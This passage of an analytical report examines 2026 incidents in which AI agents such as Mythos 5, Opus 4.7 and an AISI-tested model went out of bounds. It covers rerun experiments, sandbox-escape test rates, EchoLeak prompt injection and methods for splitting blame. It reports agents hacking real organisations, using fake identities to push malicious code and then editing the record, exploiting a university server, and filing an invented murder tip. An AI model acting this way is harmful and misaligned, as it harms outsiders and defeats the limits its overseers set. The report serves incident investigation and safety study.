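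Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. The translations gave some hints that the model registered the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic did not find that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### Rerunning Mythos 5 with different evidence

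If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it less likely to attack. Anthropic tested this with resampling experiments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the record of the incident and cut it off just before an important action.
2. Change one thing, such as the information the model has just received.
3. Let the model continue from there, many times over.
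4. Count how often it still takes the action, and compare this with reruns of the unedited record.

Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 record at two points, one when the model was exploring what it could reach and had not yet done any harm, and the other when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers then added details that made the systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake.

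When the model saw signs of a real system at the second point, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun it wrote that it was probably looking at the real package library, or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

The result is strong evidence against the simple version of the July diagnosis, though a model can write that something *might* be real without thinking it probably is. When Anthropic asked directly whether the actions could affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they could in 17 per cent of reruns with the realistic evidence and 10 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The added details may have changed what the model wrote more than what it expected to happen.

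Even so, the charge of recklessness does not depend on whether the model sincerely expected a simulation. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a gun is loaded and fires it at a stranger is reckless, even if the estimate is honest.

In a further version, Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never continued with its original route to publishing the package, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its belief about whether it was in a simulation therefore affected its behaviour, but it stopped reliably only when it was certain that the system was real.

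Reminders worked for a short time. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the last thing it read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. In July the company had suggested that clear limits in the original instructions would probably have kept Claude off the internet. They might have, but this experiment is a reason for caution about runs lasting thousands of turns. It does not test the suggestion directly, because the reminders came after the model had already begun to go wrong.

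### What stopped Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. Anthropic first added a registration record showing that the target was an established business. The model took some action against the target in 67 per cent of reruns with this record, compared with 69 per cent without it. The small difference is unsurprising, because the model had already accepted that the company was real.

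The researchers then added a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted. The rate fell to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining access involved reading data rather than changing it or trying to get past security. A stronger message from the person running the test, saying that access was prohibited, reduced the rate to zero.

Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted on the assumption that the organisers had arranged access to a real company. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes in 75 per cent of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It could recognise that it lacked permission when questioned, but it almost never raised the issue during the attack. Explicit limits in the instructions would probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

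Reruns of the research model weaken one of Anthropic's July reasons for reassurance, which was that the model had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

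Allowing the research model to quit had a much larger effect. After Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model quit in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. This result and the January run, in which a model tried eight times to quit, suggest that giving models impossible tasks they could not quit was an important cause of at least two of the four incidents.

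These experiments share some weaknesses. The reruns start from a record in which the model has often already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue misbehaving. Other AI models graded most of the answers, and Anthropic could not check them all. The comparisons between edited and unedited records are more reliable than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both results similarly.

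### Newer models in a simulated version

Anthropic also built new tests from scratch. In one, models could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside its stated limits, on a simulated internet. In another, models had ordinary programming work that they could not finish without trying to get out of their sandbox. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
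|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe harm here included faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, which had attacked real organisations. Older models may do less harm partly because they are less capable, so their lower rates do not prove that they have better tendencies. In July, Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. The results do not show a steady improvement, since Mythos 5 was more advanced than Opus 4.7 and behaved far worse.

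The percentages are not estimates of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use, because the program running the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often customers' work creates similar conditions. The models also committed severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that does something harmful in a simulation it has correctly recognised may behave better on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had been equally ready to call the real internet a simulation.

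Anthropic also built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried it out, but an experimental version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards, did so in 38 per cent of runs. In a later test, Mythos 5 misused material outside its sandbox in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Anthropic's newest models did so in at most 1.6 per cent, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). However, Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models often suspected they were being tested.

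### A decision made during training

Anthropic found no single source for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find that one of its own decisions had probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on a few exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting that. The other version did not get these exercises, and Anthropic also changed some of that version's rewards to discourage needless questions.

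Staff found the second version much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

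In a later experiment, Anthropic took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with a larger set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is good evidence that such training helps, but it does not measure how much harm the original decision did, because the larger set was not available at the time.

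Mythos 5's recklessness was a property of the model, but its makers had also preferred a version that was more pleasant to use. The choice was understandable given the test results they had at the time.

### Isolation would still have prevented the incidents

Anthropic has not withdrawn its view that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. It still calls the configuration error the proximate, or most immediate, cause. This is consistent with the new diagnosis, because harm on this scale required both the open connection and the models' recklessness.

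The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, since one faulty environment was behind all four incidents. But the article also says in summary that the environment accidentally lied to the model and the model believed it, which does not fit Opus 4.7, because that model recognised that its target was real.

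If the connection had been closed, Mythos 5 would have harmed nobody during the test, but Anthropic might not have discovered how far the model would go. Some work also requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given it access, so a mistaken connection cannot explain those actions.

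### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Models from two other companies reached the internet through Irregular's tests. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reported that OpenAI said in August that a model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. This incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. According to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and learned of the incident only when Irregular told it. CTV News carried a report that the model had altered the outside company's internal systems. Meta promised a full account but does not appear to have published one. A US Senate letter released by the Office of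 Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked which isolation and monitoring standards applied to the test, and whether Meta and Irregular had followed them. Meta's answer would help show whether Meta, like Anthropic, had relied on its supplier without checking.

Irregular says that its staff normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but missed this little-known web address through "human oversight". It typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which may have left little time for checking. Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It adds that ordinary monitoring tools struggle to find bad behaviour in tests where the model is supposed to attack things. This is a fair point about the models' actions, but a connection to the public internet is much easier to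 detect.

Security specialists were unimpressed by Irregular's account. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward says that the company gives three incompatible reasons for the matching name: a missed check, an obscure address, and addresses registered after the test is designed. The first two are compatible, since an obscure address is easier to miss. The third matters more, because repeating the check before each run, as Irregular now proposes, would help mainly if the address did not exist when the test was designed.

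Woodward also objects to Irregular's claim that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, not separate incidents. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The matching name explains what happened to Opus 4.7's victim, but not the package on PyPI or the company the research model attacked. Irregular does not say how many incidents there were in total.

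Irregular argues that the attacks on the real website reveal nothing notable about any particular model, because the site's security was poor and most advanced models could have broken in. This is a reasonable claim about capability, but it does not show that the models' behaviour was unremarkable, because several companies' models may share the same bad tendency.

### METR's investigation

Almost everything known about how Claude behaved comes from Anthropic. The September findings are more believable than the July ones because they are less flattering to the company. They still favour Anthropic in some ways, since they present its newer models as safer and support its case for slowing AI development across the industry. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check that part of the analysis.

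Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's own report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's study of 5 November concerns the speed of Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

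The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, among other things, how a model's motives arose in training and whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. Interviews with Anthropic's staff could also clarify the misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company has said who, if anyone, was responsible for confirming that the connection was closed.

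## How to tell organisational causes from AI-specific ones

Anthropic changed its diagnosis after rerunning its models with one thing altered at a time. Few investigators can do that. They usually have only a company's statement, some news reports and perhaps part of the record, and must work out what would have happened if the model or its surroundings had been different. Four versions of the counterfactual test make that reasoning more careful, though each can mislead.

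### Four tests

One test is to imagine replacing the model with a person, a simple script or a weaker model. If the replacement would have done the same harm, the model's own properties mattered little. For example, if an agent sent customer records to a stranger because somebody mistyped an address, a script would have done the same, so the typing error explains the event. The test's weakness is that the answer depends on the replacement. Unlike a script, a person has common sense and fears prison, and a weaker model may differ from a stronger one in its tendencies as well as its skill.

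Another test is to change the model and keep the environment the same. If one model does harm much more often than another, the difference must come from the models. But this test cannot reveal a fault that all the models share, because swapping one for another leaves the fault in place.

When an incident can't be rerun, researchers can only imagine how it would have gone with a different AI. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each of 214 incidents, known mostly from news reports, would still have happened if the AI had had the traits that workers prefer, such as being practical instead of imaginative. They concluded that mismatched traits caused 83 per cent of the incidents, and that developers might be responsible for 74 per cent of the mismatches.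 But the study inferred the developers' role from a survey of 197 developers' preferences, and these were not the people who built the systems. The 74 per cent therefore measures how often developers in general favour the harmful trait, which is weak evidence about who caused any particular incident.

An investigator can also keep the model the same and change its environment, as Anthropic did in its reruns. The result may apply only to that model. For example, a notice forbidding access greatly reduced Opus 4.7's attacks, but Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it saw evidence that its target was real. The test also requires access to the model, which OpenAI restricted after the Hugging Face intrusion.

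The remaining test is to identify which single repair would have prevented the harm. This is the most useful test for managers, but it favours organisational explanations because closing a network connection is easy to picture, while nobody knows exactly how to give a model better judgement. The test is also open to hindsight bias, and its result depends on how narrowly the investigator defines the harm. For example, blocking one website would prevent a repeat on that site but not on other sites.

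### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data without permission. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quotes a report in The Verge that the answer was meant only for the engineer who requested it. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

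A Meta spokesperson blamed human error, saying that the employee knew the advice came from a bot and could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, instead describes a rogue agent that acted without approval. The entry is weak evidence because an AI wrote the summary from news coverage.

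The employee would probably have followed the same wrong answer from a trusted colleague and exposed the same data, so the bad advice did not have to come from an AI. But a colleague would not normally publish a private answer without asking, so the unapproved post is a better candidate for an AI-specific cause. Whether the post mattered depends on what the engineer would have done with a private answer. They might have spotted the mistake if they were careful, or pasted the answer into the forum if they were busy. Posting the response was an action that nobody had approved, although the spokesperson also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response".

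If Meta had let the agent read the forum but not write to it, the engineer would at least have had a chance to check the answer. Requiring a second person to approve any change that opens access to user data would have been a better fix, because it would also catch bad advice from people. The incident therefore looks mainly organisational, with a smaller contribution from the agent. A more capable model would probably have given a correct answer here, whereas in the hacking tests greater capability let the models do more damage.

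### The connection that AISI opened deliberately

Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents access on purpose so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

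In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

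Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing filters. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but the set-up does not explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to go out of bounds, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in fifty.

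That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI was also comparing two different simulated networks, and some prompts contained mistakes, so the comparison between models is fair only if both faced the same conditions equally often. The evidence that Mythos 5 was worse is therefore moderate, though it fits Anthropic's own results for the model.

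The faulty prompts led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits, which probably encouraged them to look outside those limits. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so an impossible task was not a necessary condition. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed this instruction. Replacing the agents with a professional tester or a script suggests an AI-specific cause, because the tester would have known not to deceive strangers and the script would have stopped.

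The repair test points to AISI as the source of the problem. If AISI had allowed only downloads from approved sites, the agents could have fetched their tools without writing to anybody. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk for this kind of evaluation with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

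This lapse is harder to excuse because AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Four days is a short time to review every test, but pausing one takes minutes, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. The most serious attack required both AISI's decision and Mythos 5's willingness to deceive people.

### Claude on real websites

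On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported a mixed group of less serious incidents, found by searching the records of its tests and internal work. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

The clearest example involved a university's public analysis tool. When the tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In the model's place, a human researcher would probably have written to the university or given up, a script would have stopped, and a weaker model might not have found the flaw. All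 three replacements suggest an AI-specific cause. Isolating the model would have prevented the intrusion, but it would also have blocked access to a tool that the university offered to everyone.

In another case, a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work, not an evaluation, when the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave each visitor an access token. The model used a token to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Bad test design cannot explain this incident, but Anthropic could still have restricted what the model did online.

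The false tip to Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The page had not described a suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

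Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences, according to the Greek news site Reporter. It had not forbidden filling in forms in general. The replacement test gives opposite results depending on whether a script or a person replaces the model. A script that filled in forms on random pages would also have sent the police nonsense, so the mistake was running such a test on live websites. But a person with the same instructions would have understood that inventing a witness to a murder is different from typing "test" into a search box. The model's poor judgement and Anthropic's test design were both causes.

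Nothing had blocked the model, so "persistence" does not describe this case well. Anthropic thinks that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, though after July the company has good reason to be cautious about inferring a model's beliefs from a transcript, and it has said that its view may change. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems, so the tip is a borderline security incident, but running commands on the university's server clearly is one.

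Running the test on saved copies of the web pages would have been the most reliable fix. A rule against submitting forms might have failed. In a different test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted forms several times because it expected a confirmation page to follow.

The slow discovery had a purely organisational cause. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). If the tip had reached detectives, the delay could have left them following an invented lead for 81 days.

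Anthropic's response addressed both kinds of cause. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and began to remove or fix training exercises that had rewarded models for working around restrictions. If those exercises strengthened the models' tendency to do this, people at Anthropic had unintentionally helped to create it.

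### Why shares of blame are not unique

When an incident has both kinds of cause, there is no single correct way to split it between them by percentage. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80% of its runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. If we assume that closing the connection to outside systems would reduce either model's rate to 0, closing it would lower Mythos 5's rate by about 80 percentage points, and switching to Mythos 5.1 instead would lower it by about 50. These reductions add up to more than the original 80%, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

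With the older model and an open connection, the harm is 0.8. Closing the connection removes all of it, while changing the model instead removes 0.5. These reductions add up to 1.3, more than the total harm, because either repair alone would prevent some of the same harmful runs. The credit each repair gets therefore depends on which is made first.

| Order of repairs | Reduction from closing the connection | Reduction from changing the model |
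|---|---|---|
| Connection first | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from cooperation. Write v(C) for the reduction from closing the connection alone, v(M) for the reduction from changing the model alone and v(C, M) for the reduction from both. The connection's value is then

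½ · v(C) + ½ · [v(C, M) − v(M)] = ½ · 0.8 + ½ · (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.55,

and the model's value is

½ · v(M) + ½ · [v(C, M) − v(C)] = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.25.

Each value measures how much one repair would reduce the harm on average if both orders of repair were equally likely. The two values add up to exactly 0.8, so they look like true shares, but they do not mean that the people who left the connection open deserve 69 per cent of the blame. Blame also depends on what those people knew and what their job required, and the calculation includes neither.

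The shares also depend on how an investigator describes the repairs. Suppose the laboratory and its supplier could each have closed the connection alone. That makes three repairs, and changing the model reduces harm only if it comes before the other two, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Its value falls from 0.25 to about 0.17, though the incident is the same. The choice of replacement model also changes the shares. If the replacement did harm in 0.1 of runs, the original two repairs would have values of 0.45 for closing the connection and 0.35 for changing the model.

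For practical purposes, the four original rates are more useful than any shares calculated from them. On these assumptions, a laboratory that can keep the connection closed would not lower its rate any further by changing the model. A laboratory that needs an open connection, as AISI thought it did, would lower its rate by 0.5. The average of 0.25 is wrong for both. The assumed rate of zero with a closed connection may also be too low, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had meant to keep closed.

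### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a more detailed way to sort causes, based on methods from aviation and other dangerous industries. It divides them into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools or a web page containing hidden commands.
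- Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent did with its information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan incorrectly.

In the AISI case, the training that made Mythos 5 so persistent would be a system factor, the faulty prompts and open connection would be contextual factors, and the decision to deceive a maintainer would be a cognitive error. These groups do not correspond neatly to organisational and AI-specific causes, because system factors include both the instructions people write and the tendencies that emerge from training. According to the paper, the groups can also overlap, and it recommends choosing whichever helps to find a repair.

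The framework best covers what happened inside and immediately around the agent. It has no main group for how managers respond to a warning, so an investigator could use it to describe how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and still miss the 27 June advice to let the run continue.

EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Public information is not enough to tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Improving the model's understanding might fix a mistake, but knowingly following malicious instructions would suggest a bad disposition. To tell which happened, investigators would need the assistant's full inputs, reasoning and actions, along with records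 of changes to Microsoft's defences.

Companies have to keep such records long enough for somebody to ask for them. According to the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer in some cases. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip. If a customer's agent had sent the tip under the default rule, the record might have been gone by then.

Even with good records, investigators may disagree. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently because classifications serve different purposes, such as sorting incidents by cause or by harm. The paper describes a scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". The "potential" label would suit the unapproved post at Meta until someone establishes what the engineer would have done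 with a private answer.

METR has proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Investigators might also retrain the model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could trace a disposition to its source, which none of the four tests can do, but retraining a large model is expensive.

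Investigators following METR's proposal would learn more about models than about managers. Interviews could reveal who ignored a warning, but only if the company let investigators ask, and OpenAI kept its own response outside the agreed scope. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts first. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. METR already works with AISI, so the review will be independent of the staff who ran the test but not fully independent of their employer.

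### Treating a model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat models in sensitive jobs much as it treats employees with access to secrets. AI models now have authorised access to sensitive systems, including classified networks, and in experiments they have sabotaged work, lied and tried to get around supervision. The paper concludes that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people.

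The memo also notes that many American insider programmes define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. It recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will end its access.

An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to determine what a model believed. Official definitions of insider risk already include carelessness, so an agency could withdraw Mythos 5's access without deciding whether the model thought the internet was simulated. The memo also acknowledges that behaviour in artificial experiments may not occur in real use, though the incidents of July 2026 make that caveat less reassuring.

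A model and an employee may do similar damage, but the ways of preventing it differ, so "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. Anthropic could come close to rerunning Claude from the moment before an incident to see what would have stopped it, which Google could not do with Linwei Ding and his first upload. The threat of prison may deter an engineer but not a model. Copies of the same model can also share a tendency to be dishonest, whereas one dishonest employee does not make the next one dishonest. Vetting one copy therefore tells an employer a good deal about the others, but a mistake in vetting affects them all.

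The comparison with insiders also fits some incidents better than others. Meta's agent had authorised access to the forum that it misused. OpenAI's agents began as insiders on OpenAI's own systems but had no authorised access at Hugging Face. Calling a model an insider does not make its behaviour the only cause, because somebody decided what access to give it. An employer that calls a model a rogue insider can avoid examining its own decisions, much as Equifax did by dismissing one manager.

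### Who benefits from each explanation

Human error is a convenient explanation for a company that sells AI agents or wants its staff to use them. Meta blamed the employee who followed its agent's advice, and so avoided saying that the agent was unreliable. Blaming human error also implies a cheap remedy, such as another warning or more staff training. Landymore adds that Meta might have wanted to play down an embarrassing event or to present it as a sign of AI's growing power, and that outsiders can't tell which.

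An explanation that blames the AI can be true even if it is also good publicity. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents in AISI's test were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. Little supports this suspicion. AISI does not sell the models, and in its report it admits several mistakes of its own and says GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken the site's rules.

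Safety researchers also have interests. Three of the insider memo's four authors, including Pistillo, work at Apollo Research, which tests models for the kind of behaviour the memo describes. METR recommends a kind of investigation that it carries out itself.

Public authorities often have less need to decide which kind of cause was larger. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic's safeguards and its delay, both of which the company could change quickly, without needing to work out why Claude invented a witness. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House called the October incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use". Officials said the same day that AI companies must notify the people affected and deal with such incidents. That duty makes sense whether the main cause was organisational or AI-specific, because only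 the company can search its records and stop its model.

AISI's admission that it was too slow to reconsider its internet policy is more persuasive than Meta's criticism of an employee, because the admission embarrasses the institute. Meta's account may still be mostly right. The company could support its account by publishing the agent's instructions and permissions, the answer the agent posted, and the checks the employee was supposed to make before opening the data.

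## What the cases share, where they differ and what the laboratories changed

Comparing the incidents makes it harder for a company to explain any one of them as bad luck. The table lists the main incidents and the most important organisational cause of each. It also gives a judgement, based on the same counterfactual tests as before, of whether an AI model's capability or disposition was also necessary for the incident. The last column shows the time from the start of each incident until somebody noticed it.

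| Incident | Main organisational cause | AI-specific cause also necessary? | Who noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | Process | No | Equifax | 76 days |
| Google, copied files, 2022–23 | Insider | No | Someone outside Google | 19 months |
| OpenAI, staff forum, 2023 | Access | No | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft, signing key, 2023 | Process | No | A customer | About a month |
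| xAI, copied files, 2025 (alleged) | Insider | No | xAI | A few weeks |
| Meta, wrong advice, 2026 | Process | Possibly | Not public | Two hours at most |
| Anthropic, draft announcements, 2026 | Process | No | A journalist | Not public |
| Anthropic, Claude Code source, 2026 | Process | No | An outside researcher | Not public |
| OpenAI, poisoned library, 2026 | Process | No | Not public | Under two weeks |
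| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, 2026 | Access | Yes | Hugging Face | 5 days at most; 9 for OpenAI |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, 2026 | Access | Yes | Anthropic | Up to seven months |
| OpenAI's and Meta's models in Irregular's tests, 2026 | Access | Yes | Irregular | Not public |
| AISI's hacking challenge, 2026 | Access | Yes | AISI | Three days |
| Claude's false police tip, 2026 | Access | Probably | Anthropic | 72 days |
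| OpenAI, hidden recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Insider | No | OpenAI | About a month |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, 2026 | Access | Possibly | Anthropic, in part | Not public |

Some entries reduce a complicated event to one word. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared service, which is an access problem, but staff could have stopped them in June by acting on an alert, which is a process problem. The time taken also depends on where one starts counting. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to the shared service on 20 April, three months before the company traced the attack to its own models.

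No row gives staffing and priorities as the main cause. That probably reflects gaps in the evidence more than the actual causes, because outsiders can see an open connection but seldom see a manager turn down a request. Anthropic has published one example of such pressure. It says that by spring 2026 it was producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them, and faulty ones were piling up faster than staff could fix them. It suspects that the faults that got through contributed to its models' later behaviour.

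### Patterns in the organisational causes

Almost every row includes access broader than the task required. Investigators can nearly always find such access after a break-in, because the intruder has reached something they should not have. The finding is more informative where narrower access would have caused little disruption, as with the credential that OpenAI's test jobs shared, than where people needed the access for their work, as Ding did for many of the files he copied.

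Companies with no known break-in also commonly give people and programs more access than they need. In April 2026 Anthropic began reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retiring shared internal services, which suggests that access had been too broad. Broad access therefore helps explain how far an incident spread, but it does not predict well which company will have one.

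Both OpenAI and Anthropic guarded their tests less closely than their products. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic gives the plausible reason that a test looks harmless when all the companies in it are invented. Staff judged the danger by what an intruder could steal from the test environment, but they should have judged it by what the model could do from there.

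Anthropic's work with contractors had a similar gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors paid to give feedback on the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed what the filters would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them inadequately. The contractors had permission to use the models, so this was not strictly a security incident, but the failure did not depend on a model misbehaving.

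Warnings failed in two ways. At Equifax, the notice about the software flaw never reached the people who could install the patch. At OpenAI on 27 June, and at Google when an investigator questioned Ding, someone received the warning but judged it harmless. Anthropic reports the second problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms. A better mailing list would help only in a case like Equifax's. The other cases need a rule for how much evidence a person must have before dismissing a warning.

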